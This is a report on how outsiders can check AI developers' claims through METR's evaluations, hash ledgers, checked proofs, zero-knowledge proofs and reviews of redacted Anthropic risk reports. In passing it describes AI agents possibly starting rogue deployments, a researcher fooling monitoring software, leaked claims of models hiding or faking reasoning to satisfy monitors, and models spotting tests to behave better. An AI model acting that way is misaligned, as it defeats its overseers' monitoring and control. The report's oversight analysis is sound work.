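Companies can also let an evaluator study models they haven't announced. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, along with non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

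METR's *Progress Report* (2026) includes some evidence that METR could not have obtained by querying the models. According to the report, information about the models' architecture showed that they couldn't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. This matters because people who monitor a model's written reasoning need to know that it can't do all its planning elsewhere. The companies also told METR that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible, but these statements are weaker evidence.

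In a separate exercise covered by the report, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks and disabled or fooled its monitoring software with modest effort. An outsider with only the model could not have tested that software.

METR first wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public information METR could use. The companies had no right to approve the public report. In it, METR states that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers therefore depend on METR's judgement of the missing passages rather than the companies'.

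METR acknowledges the limits of that assurance. It objected to redactions only when they seemed serious, and did not flag the removal of some interesting supporting details. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because it needs good relations with the companies, which also give it access and tokens for its research.

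A company could also leave the pilot without METR telling anyone, provided it had not yet approved the use of its information. It could read its private report, dislike the findings and withdraw. Outsiders could not distinguish it from a company that had never taken part, so bad news could stay hidden, as in Dye's model. The four companies that stayed may therefore give too favourable a picture of the industry, although there is no evidence that any company left.

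### Models known only by mention

Outsiders know of some models only because a developer or its employees have mentioned them. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes a "Model 2" that the company used heavily for coding and generating data but did not plan to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release.

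Secondary reports garbled even this simple explanation. An AI-generated entry on a monitoring site, OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), said that Anthropic was withholding Model 2 because of concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described both Model 2 and another internal model, Model 1, as successors to Mythos 5. But *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the 186-page document, described Model 1 as broadly similar to existing models.

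The figures that Mowshowitz collected are hard to interpret without access to the model. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index of general capability, a lead he equates to about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it a full range of general skills. It could also have been too dangerous to release or too useful to competitors, but outsiders can't test any of these explanations.

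Anthropic itself was unsure about some of Model 2's capabilities. It was less confident than before that AI was not dangerously accelerating its research, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Publishing more results from such tests would not help outsiders much. They would need access to the model or to records of how the company's researchers use it.

Leaks provide even less to check. The employees who spoke to Mills in November 2026 described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than the public ones, and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a false version to satisfy monitors. The sources were numerous but anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. The article also doesn't identify which company's models did this, so an evaluator couldn't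 easily follow up the claim.

The companies' replies did not settle the matter. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

There is better public evidence that the models are powerful than that they are hard to control. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. To check a claim that a model deceives its monitors, they would need the model, its logs or both.

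*Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that audits cover models that companies use only internally. METR's pilot covered such models, but its assessment period ended in March 2026, five months before Anthropic mentioned Model 2. METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment late that year.

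## Can a claim be proved without revealing the method?

A developer can often prove a narrow claim with an exact meaning without revealing the method or letting an evaluator such as METR inside the company. For example, it can prove that it had a certain file on a certain date, that a theorem is true, or that it has designed a quantum circuit of a certain size. No comparable technique exists for proving that a model is safe.

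### Hash commitments

A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, called a hash. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, "hello" becomes a string that starts with 2cf24dba, while "Hello" becomes one that starts with 185f8db3. A developer can publish a document's hash today and the document later. Anyone can then recompute the hash to check that the document hasn't changed.

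This works because a good hash is binding and hiding. It is binding because nobody knows how to make two different documents with the same hash, so the developer can't swap one for another. It is hiding because nobody can work backwards from the hash to the document. But the hiding fails if the document is easy to guess. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in one of four browsers and publishes the hash of the word "Firefox". Anyone can hash the four names and see which one matches. The researcher can prevent this by adding a long random string to the document before hashing it.

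Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but couldn't safely describe most of the flaws the model had found. The hashed documents were flaw reports and working attacks, whose targets included web browsers, the Linux kernel, cryptographic libraries and a smartphone's lock screen. The researchers promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to whoever could fix it.

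The hashes prove that Anthropic had 15 files on the day it published the hashes, but not that the files describe real flaws or that Mythos Preview found those flaws. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the files "could be empty".

In July the announcement still showed all 15 hashes. Anthropic was not necessarily late, because 135 days from April 7 is August 20, and it was still reporting some of the flaws in April. But one hash covered a cryptographic library flaw that became public on the day of the announcement, so by July there was little reason to keep that report secret.

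Anthropic now makes the same kind of commitment on a much larger scale. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had listed 7,349 entries in a public ledger opened in May. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers a record of one finding, including the project, a technical description, steps to reproduce the flaw, and severity ratings. Until Anthropic notifies the software's maintainers, the ledger shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic reveals the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure window closes, and anyone can then download the record and recompute its hash.

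The dashboard has no running total of opened commitments. The nearest figure comes from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 2,736 entries after an update in late August:

| Status in August 2026 | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed, with the project named | 202 |
| Reported to the maintainer, no confirmed fix | 2,096 |
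| Not yet reported | 191 |
| Withdrawn | 245 |
| Duplicate | 2 |

On this count, Anthropic had opened about 7% of its commitments. In June, when the figure was 27 entries, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found that Anthropic had also kept ten findings sealed past its own 90-day deadline, although its policy allows exceptions. Repairs are slow too. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629.

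The ledger's dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or published the hash. A commitment proves only that a document existed by the time outsiders first saw the hash, so if two teams found the same flaw, the hash's publication date is better evidence of who found it first than the ledger's date.

Another problem with commitments is that their owner can choose which ones to open. Someone could publish the hashes of a hundred guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a hash, so outsiders can count the ones it withdraws. In August it had withdrawn more entries than it had marked as fixed. The withdrawn entries weren't necessarily all mistakes, because editing a record produces a new hash and Anthropic withdraws the old one.

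Once Anthropic opens a record, others can check whether it is correct. The outside security firms that Anthropic hired had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed by November, though that figure includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by August, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high in severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic attributes the gap to project-specific rules that maintainers often apply and Claude doesn't have. Garrity also cites Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer program curl. Of the five findings that Mythos reported there, three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a real vulnerability.

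### Results that anyone can check

A mathematical proof or a working attack can be much stronger evidence than a hash, because outsiders can test the result itself. The developer usually has to publish the result, but can still keep its model, training and prompts secret.

For mathematics, the strictest test is a proof checker such as Lean. The author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones. The check is the same whether a person or an unreleased AI model wrote the proof.

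On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. About 45% of the manuscripts, roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer can check (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, 2026). A proof checker rejects a step that depends on such an error without relying on a human reader to notice it.

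The proofs show that the theorems are true, but they reveal much less about how good the model is. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Progress on 372 of them is a success rate of about 9%, but outsiders have to trust OpenAI's count of the problems it tried. If the true number had been 40,000, the rate would have been under 1%, with no effect on whether the proofs were correct. The proofs also don't help outsiders estimate what the project cost.

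OpenAI could have made the success rate easier to check by publishing a hash of its problem list before starting. Even then, outsiders would have had to trust that it hadn't published hashes of several lists and revealed only the one with the highest success rate.

A proof also can't establish where its ideas came from. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, with a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science (2026), in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts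 to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

Checking the theorem again won't show who deserves the credit. If Buckmaster and Alpöge had published a hash of their draft during the summer, they could now prove what they had written and when. The hash wouldn't prove copying, since two teams can have the same idea independently. An investigator would need OpenAI's records, such as its staff's instructions to the agents, the agents' logs and the model's training data.

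Cryptographic attacks vary a great deal in how easy they are to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained the difference on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, after Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and a simplified version of AES in July 2026. The table combines his account with figures from Anthropic:

| | HAWK | AES with 7 of its 10 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improvement | About 2^38 operations instead of 2^64 to recover a key for the smallest version | 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack |
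| Can anyone run it? | Yes, in a few hours on a weakened version | No, it needs about 2^89 operations |
| Time to find it | About 60 hours, including checks | About a week |
| Time to check it | Outsiders can run the code | Nearly a month for two researchers |

Outsiders can run the HAWK code and see whether it recovers a secret key. But the AES attack would take about 20 years on a machine that could perform a billion billion encryptions a second, and the attacker would also have to persuade the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice. People therefore have to check the analysis on paper, and Green wasn't sure the speed-up would hold up once someone worked out every detail. A Lean proof could help, he wrote, but experts would still need to confirm that the formal theorem means what everyone thinks it means.

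Anthropic reported that each attack cost roughly $100,000 in computing and that the model had worked mostly on its own. Running the HAWK code confirms neither statement. For AES, Anthropic also released the model's written reasoning from the session that produced the main idea. This is better evidence about how the discovery happened, although Anthropic chose which session to publish.

A developer could also demonstrate a runnable attack without publishing it. An outsider would choose a secret key, give the developer only what an attacker would normally see, and wait for the developer to send back the key. The developer would have practically no chance of guessing the key, and the outsider would learn almost nothing about the method. Anthropic's researchers used a similar test on their own attack on a shortened version of LEA, a cipher for small devices. They could pick a random key and confirm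 that the attack recovered it within hours, which made them much more confident in this attack than in the AES result. Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to support their December 2026 findings this way, if those attacks can be run.

### Google's zero-knowledge proof

Google couldn't give such a demonstration for its quantum circuits, because no existing quantum computer can run them. It also didn't want to make an unsupported claim. Babbush and Neven argued that unsubstantiated estimates could themselves harm cryptocurrencies, whose value depends partly on public confidence. Google therefore published its zero-knowledge proof in March 2026.

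Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* illustrates zero-knowledge proofs with a program that adds two secret numbers. Someone runs the program and publishes the total, 5, along with a proof that the program ran correctly. Readers can be sure that the numbers add to 5, but can't tell whether they were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

In Google's case, the secret input was a circuit and the program was a long series of tests. Babbush and colleagues describe what the program did:

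1. It computed a hash of the secret circuit and made the hash public, which tied the proof to that circuit.
2. It used the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 test inputs that were effectively random. This kept Google from simply choosing inputs that its circuit handled well.
3. It simulated the circuit on each input and compared the output with the right answer. The task was to add two points on the elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses, which is the most expensive part of the attack. An ordinary computer can simulate this kind of circuit.
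4. It counted the circuit's qubits, Toffoli gates and total operations, and confirmed that they were within public limits.

Google ran this program inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that turns a record of every step into a short proof that the program ran as written. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit. The statement itself reveals a little, such as Google's use of a technique called windowed arithmetic, but all recent work on the problem uses that technique.

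The 9,024 tests cover a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so a slightly faulty circuit could pass. If a circuit gives wrong answers on a share p of all inputs, and each test is an independent random draw, its chance of passing every test is (1 − p)^9024:

| Share of inputs with wrong answers | Chance of passing all 9,024 tests |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | Less than 1 in 10^39 |
| 0.1% | 0.012%, or about 1 in 8,300 |
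| 0.01% | 41% |

The calculation also assumes that the prover gets only one attempt. A dishonest prover could keep making trivial changes to the circuit, each of which would generate a new set of tests, until one version passed. If the circuit were wrong on 0.1% of inputs, this would take about 8,300 attempts on average, which a cheat with enough computing power might manage. At 1%, it would be infeasible. Google therefore formally claims only that the circuit is right on at least 99% of inputs.

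An accuracy of 99% is enough for this purpose, because the quantum attack tolerates some errors. According to Babbush and colleagues, if 1% of the values are wrong, the attack fails at most 1% of the time. But the full attack repeats the addition 28 times, and Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* pointed out that Google had not explained how the errors combine. If they add up, a 1% error rate becomes 28% at worst, and an attacker who failed could try again.

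Symbolic Software, a cryptography consultancy, also listed what the proof leaves out. The proof covers only the addition step of the attack. It doesn't cover Google's estimate that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits would be enough, which depends on hardware that nobody has built at that scale. Because the circuit is secret, outsiders can only confirm the claim Google chose to make, not look for mistakes in the design or ways to improve it.

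Open circuits don't have this limitation, because anyone who doubts the result can run more tests. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, tested a repaired version of an openly developed circuit on 100,000 fresh inputs and detected no failures. A circuit that was wrong on 0.01% of inputs would have only about a 0.005% chance of passing 100,000 tests, compared with 41% for Google's 9,024. Google could have run more tests too, but each one adds to the considerable computation needed to produce a zero-knowledge proof.

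### How Trail of Bits forged a proof

Two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that it had an even better circuit, although it did not have one.

| Limits stated in the proof | Google, fewer gates | Google, fewer qubits | Trail of Bits' forgery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 0 |
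| Total operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |

Trail of Bits exploited mistakes in Google's test program rather than breaking the cryptography. The program skipped some safety checks, presumably to save computing time, and did not confirm that every instruction in the circuit was valid. A carefully chosen invalid instruction could make the program carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. The program counted none of the almost 6 million Toffoli gates that the forged circuit used.

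The program also let an operation use the same qubit as input and output. Trail of Bits used this to reset qubits to zero, which breaks the rule that each gate in a quantum circuit must be reversible. The company could then write what was essentially an ordinary computer program and pass it off as a quantum circuit.

The forged proof correctly showed that Google's program had run and reported no errors, but the program didn't measure what it was supposed to. An expert would have been suspicious of a circuit with no Toffoli gates. If the forgers had claimed 2 million gates, the proof would have looked like a modest improvement on Google's, and nobody could have inspected the circuit to see that it was nonsense.

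Google has fixed the bugs, and Trail of Bits said they did not affect the scientific claims. In June, Schrottenloher published circuits of similar size, which gives the claims independent support.

Trail of Bits found the bugs because Google had published the test program with good documentation. It concluded that zero-knowledge proofs still require trust, but in programming languages, compilers and cryptographic software rather than in the scientists who would have reviewed the circuit. This seems right, and it means that a developer who hides a result should publish everything about how it tested the result. The large quantum computers Google was warning about could also eventually be used to forge its proof, because the proof relies on elliptic-curve cryptography.

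### Sealed computers and trusted reviewers

Most claims about AI models are too messy to prove mathematically, but a developer can let someone test a model without showing them its weights. One way is to run the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The developer supplies encrypted weights, and the evaluator supplies encrypted test questions. Both inspect the testing program beforehand. The chip then signs a statement identifying the program and the model by their hashes, and only the score comes out. This also protects the evaluator, because the developer never sees the questions.

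In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype and used it to run typical audit benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. This showed that the approach is feasible, but Llama 3.1's weights were already public, so no developer was relying on the system to protect a valuable secret.

The signed result is only as trustworthy as the chip that produces it. In *TEE.fail* (2025), security researchers attached an inexpensive device to a server's memory and extracted the keys that Intel's chips use to sign such statements, which would let them forge a result. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which an AI developer has in its own data centre. An evaluator who doubts the developer should insist on hardware that a third party controls.

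The older solution is to show the method to a few people whom others trust. Anthropic shared its HAWK attack with the scheme's designers in June, a month before publishing it. They were good reviewers because they knew the scheme best and had a strong incentive to find a mistake in the attack.

A case from biology shows why it matters who gets access. In 2013 Barash and Arnon, of the California Department of Public Health, reported a strain of bacteria that seemed to produce a new botulinum toxin, which they called type H. None of the standard antitoxins they tried neutralised it, so they withheld its gene sequence until a treatment existed. Other laboratories therefore couldn't use the sequence to make and test the toxin. Maslanka and colleagues (2016), at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, tested toxin from the strain and found that it resembled a hybrid of two known types,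 A and F, and that existing antitoxin against type A neutralised it. The main reason for secrecy had been mistaken, and discovering this required access to the strain. Withholding the sequence probably slowed the correction by limiting who could do this work, though it is hard to say by how much.

### Why "this model is safe" is harder to prove

Google had to prove only that a certain kind of circuit exists, and a single example is enough. To prove that a model is safe, a developer would have to show that no request leads to serious harm, and there are far too many possible requests to test. Harm is also harder to check than an elliptic-curve sum, which a program can calculate. No program can reliably decide whether an answer is harmful, and people often disagree about it.

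Random tests also work better for a circuit than for a model, because attackers don't choose their requests to a model at random. Unlike a circuit, a model might detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result.

The acceptable error rate is also far lower for a model than for a quantum attack, which is still successful if it fails 1% of the time. A model that gave dangerous answers to 1% of requests would be disastrous. To be 95% confident that dangerous answers are rarer than one in a million, an evaluator would need to test about 3 million random requests without getting a dangerous answer.

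Cryptographic proofs for that many answers would take a very long time to produce. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported that its system could prove a single run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 3 million proofs would take one machine about 85 years. Newer systems are probably faster, but the leading models are probably also much larger.

A developer can still prove some narrower claims that matter for safety. A sealed test could show that a model with a certain hash got a certain score on questions the developer had never seen. If customers could also confirm that the model answering them has the same hash, the developer couldn't test one model and sell another. But neither check would cover the filters, monitoring software and staff around the model.

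## What is lost when a safety report is redacted, late or missing?

No developer can yet prove that a model is safe, so developers argue in writing that it is. Readers can look for weaknesses only in the steps of the argument they can see, and they usually can't tell whether a redacted passage mattered. Anthropic's risk reports are a rare exception, because METR has read the withheld text of several of them since 2025 and published its opinion of what the public was missing.

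### Four tests for a redaction

In the first report in the series, a pilot published in October 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) redacted text that could help people misuse its models, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the small public benefit of publishing it. It gave the full text to METR, to an internal team that stress-tests the company's safety arguments, and to its technical staff more broadly.

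Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) applies four tests:

- Scope: what kind of information did the developer redact, and how much of it?
- Justification: does the reviewer agree with the developer's public reasons?
- Balance: do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
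- Materiality: do any of the redactions bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

The redactions were fairly small. Anthropic had removed specifics about its data filtering and training methods, the changes between model generations, and the progress of its internal research. It marked each gap in the text, and METR vouched for this so that readers could be more confident that the rest was intact. METR also accepted both of Anthropic's reasons for the redactions. It thought publishing the passages would have done little for transparency or safety, and might have done harm.

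Two of the redactions were material. Anthropic's case rested partly on Opus 4 being unreliable at complex tasks, and METR wanted to know how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability from an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The first redaction removed the evidence for this, an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", the amount of computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. The second removed the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which readers needed to judge whether the report's conclusion applied to Opus 4.1.

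METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this evidence for the public. In response, Anthropic added that it had shared the estimate and some details of the differences with METR. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists and that METR found it persuasive, but they do not know the figure. METR could not directly verify the estimate, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement of a figure that Anthropic calculated.

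As worded, the materiality test covers only a reviewer's disagreements. In this case, METR called the hidden text material even though it supported METR's agreement with Anthropic. This reading is more useful because someone who can't see the supporting evidence has less reason to accept the conclusion.

The review also led Anthropic to change the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had revised the text in response to some of METR's comments and dealt with others in conversation or in writing. Some issues in the final version were new, so METR dropped more than 11 of the original 23.

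One of the most valuable corrections came after METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Anthropic answered that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought. (Such pressure makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring.) When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR could not have learned this from the unredacted draft, because Anthropic had not yet discovered it.

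### Weak evidence in plain sight

METR's next review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, again found that the redactions did little damage. It covers a March 2026 version of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, which had five redactions. The hidden text had no large influence on METR's conclusions. Anthropic labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety, and METR had minor complaints about these labels. It found that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property, although Anthropic had accurately described it as commercially sensitive, and it would have added "operational security" to the public safety label. METR also thought Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside.

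METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Its main doubts were about public evidence. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its employees to show that Opus 4.6 could not do much on its own, and METR did not expect the survey to catch worrying new abilities reliably. METR also suspected that the model could recognise artificial tests, which would make its good behaviour in them less reassuring.

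Anthropic's private answers to METR mattered more than the text it had redacted. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers led it to drop an issue or treat it as less serious. In one case, Anthropic disclosed that an experiment had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than the report stated. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in the other experiments. Nothing in the public report marked this information as missing. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included such information, so the four tests did not cover it.

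In May 2026, METR was much more critical of a section in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued there that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that the published evidence did not adequately support this claim. The section relied on another staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

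METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of evidence that became available after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research. Publishing all the redacted text would not have fixed the argument, because Anthropic had not gathered good enough evidence.

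Anthropic revised both documents after METR commented, so METR published two reviews of each and recommended the one that covered the original. That recommendation helps readers because the original better shows how well the company assesses risk without help, although the corrected report is better evidence about the model.

### When the redactions began to matter

By its next major report, in August 2026, Anthropic had added redaction rules to its voluntary safety policy. The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July allows redactions for reasons that include legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. The company must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees must receive the full text, and they can raise concerns anonymously if they think the public version is misleading. But they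 work for the company and can't tell outsiders what the hidden passages contain.

Outside review of a risk report is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, and Anthropic's leaders decide whether a model qualifies. A report is significantly redacted if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. It is enough for any one of the chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust to think so. The trust, set up to hold the company to its mission, can also demand an outside review of any risk report, but had not used this power.

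Anthropic disclosed some embarrassing facts in its August report. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the filters had been missing for 11 months and that the company had downgraded a verdict from its February report. Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, took a favourable view of the August report, provided Anthropic had not silently left out anything worse. But Anthropic redacted one incident entirely, so the public can't judge how serious it was.

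Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review by Claude, which Anthropic asked to check whether the draft omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. Claude can compare long documents quickly and may catch honest mistakes. But it is a poor substitute for an outside reviewer, because Anthropic trained it and chose what to show it, and the report is partly about whether Claude models can be trusted.

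METR's reviews of the August report were less reassuring than its earlier ones. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the claim that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

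This is the clearest case in the series of a redaction making the developer look better. An equally skilled reader who saw only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic may have had good reasons to hide the examples, since details of what a safeguard misses can be dangerous to publish. But it could presumably have said in general terms that the hidden examples were less favourable than the visible evidence.

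METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) covered a different part of the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A public reader might have missed this partly because the two versions were worded differently. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor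 of 1.97.

The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false, but it made an estimate close to the threshold look like a firm "no". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The distinction matters in practice because a doubling of progress can also put a model over Anthropic's threshold for automated research, and a significantly redacted report on such a model needs an outside review. Evidence Anthropic keeps private can therefore help determine whether it has to show that evidence to an outsider.

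On the same day, METR published its own assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research, which is described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The figure was 1.9 on Anthropic's own capability index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and 1.4 when METR included models from every developer.

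The public got these figures, but Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. This makes the loss greater, because readers can't notice an interpretation that the reviewer overlooked or gave too little weight. They would miss little if the evidence were clear and a trustworthy reviewer reported the result.

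Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had made a similar point in September. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Published evidence also lets people judge the evaluators, so a company can't easily get away with hiring a friendly one. Competitors learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is legally and socially awkward. Cotra accepted that some redactions are unavoidable, and noted that METR had not published its own prompts or code for a recent investigation.

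The table puts the reviews side by side:

| METR's review | Subject | Did withheld text matter to METR? | Verdict on Anthropic's conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Two redactions did, and supported Anthropic | Agreed |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Not much | Agreed, with doubts about several supporting claims |
| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | The main problem was weak published evidence | Agreed, but because of other evidence |
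| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Yes, it made the monitoring look weaker | Agreed, mainly because the models were limited |
| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | Yes, it brought the estimate closer to two | Agreed that risk was low, but a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

Redactions seem to have become more important as the models improved. In 2025 Anthropic could argue that its models were too weak to do much harm, and outsiders could test that claim themselves. By late 2026 the safety argument depended more on how fast the company's research was moving and how well it monitored its own AI agents. The evidence for those claims is in company records, and much of it would interest a competitor or an attacker. That makes withholding it easier to justify, but it also does more damage to the safety argument because outsiders can't check the claims without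 those records.

Five reviews are too few to establish a trend, and METR's access changed between them. By November it had spent weeks inside the company and could see more of what was withheld from the public. But greater access does not explain the October result, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the private version of the risk report.

### One developer and one reviewer

The series covers one company that chose to invite a reviewer, and Anthropic has had some control over what METR publishes. The terms have varied:

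| Review | Anthropic's rights | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Could review the text before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement | Made no changes |
| October 2026 | Could veto the review or redact any part of it | Made no redactions; METR made minor changes after feedback |
| November 2026 | Could redact non-public information | Redacted most of the key evidence in METR's own assessment |

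METR is fairly open about these limits. In 2025 it had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check only for leaks of confidential information and would not try to approve METR's conclusions. METR said the process had not changed its conclusions or tone. It also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees separately, but had spoken to only one by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the company's.

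The terms improved in one respect in autumn 2026. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, says that Anthropic had begun its planned embedded evaluation with six METR staff and has no veto over METR's risk analysis. METR may also disclose that Anthropic has made redactions and whether its findings depend significantly on the redacted material, so readers at least know when a conclusion relies on something they can't see.

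Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company gives evaluators deep access and has them publish as much of their evidence and reasoning as they can. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable, but some relevant information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

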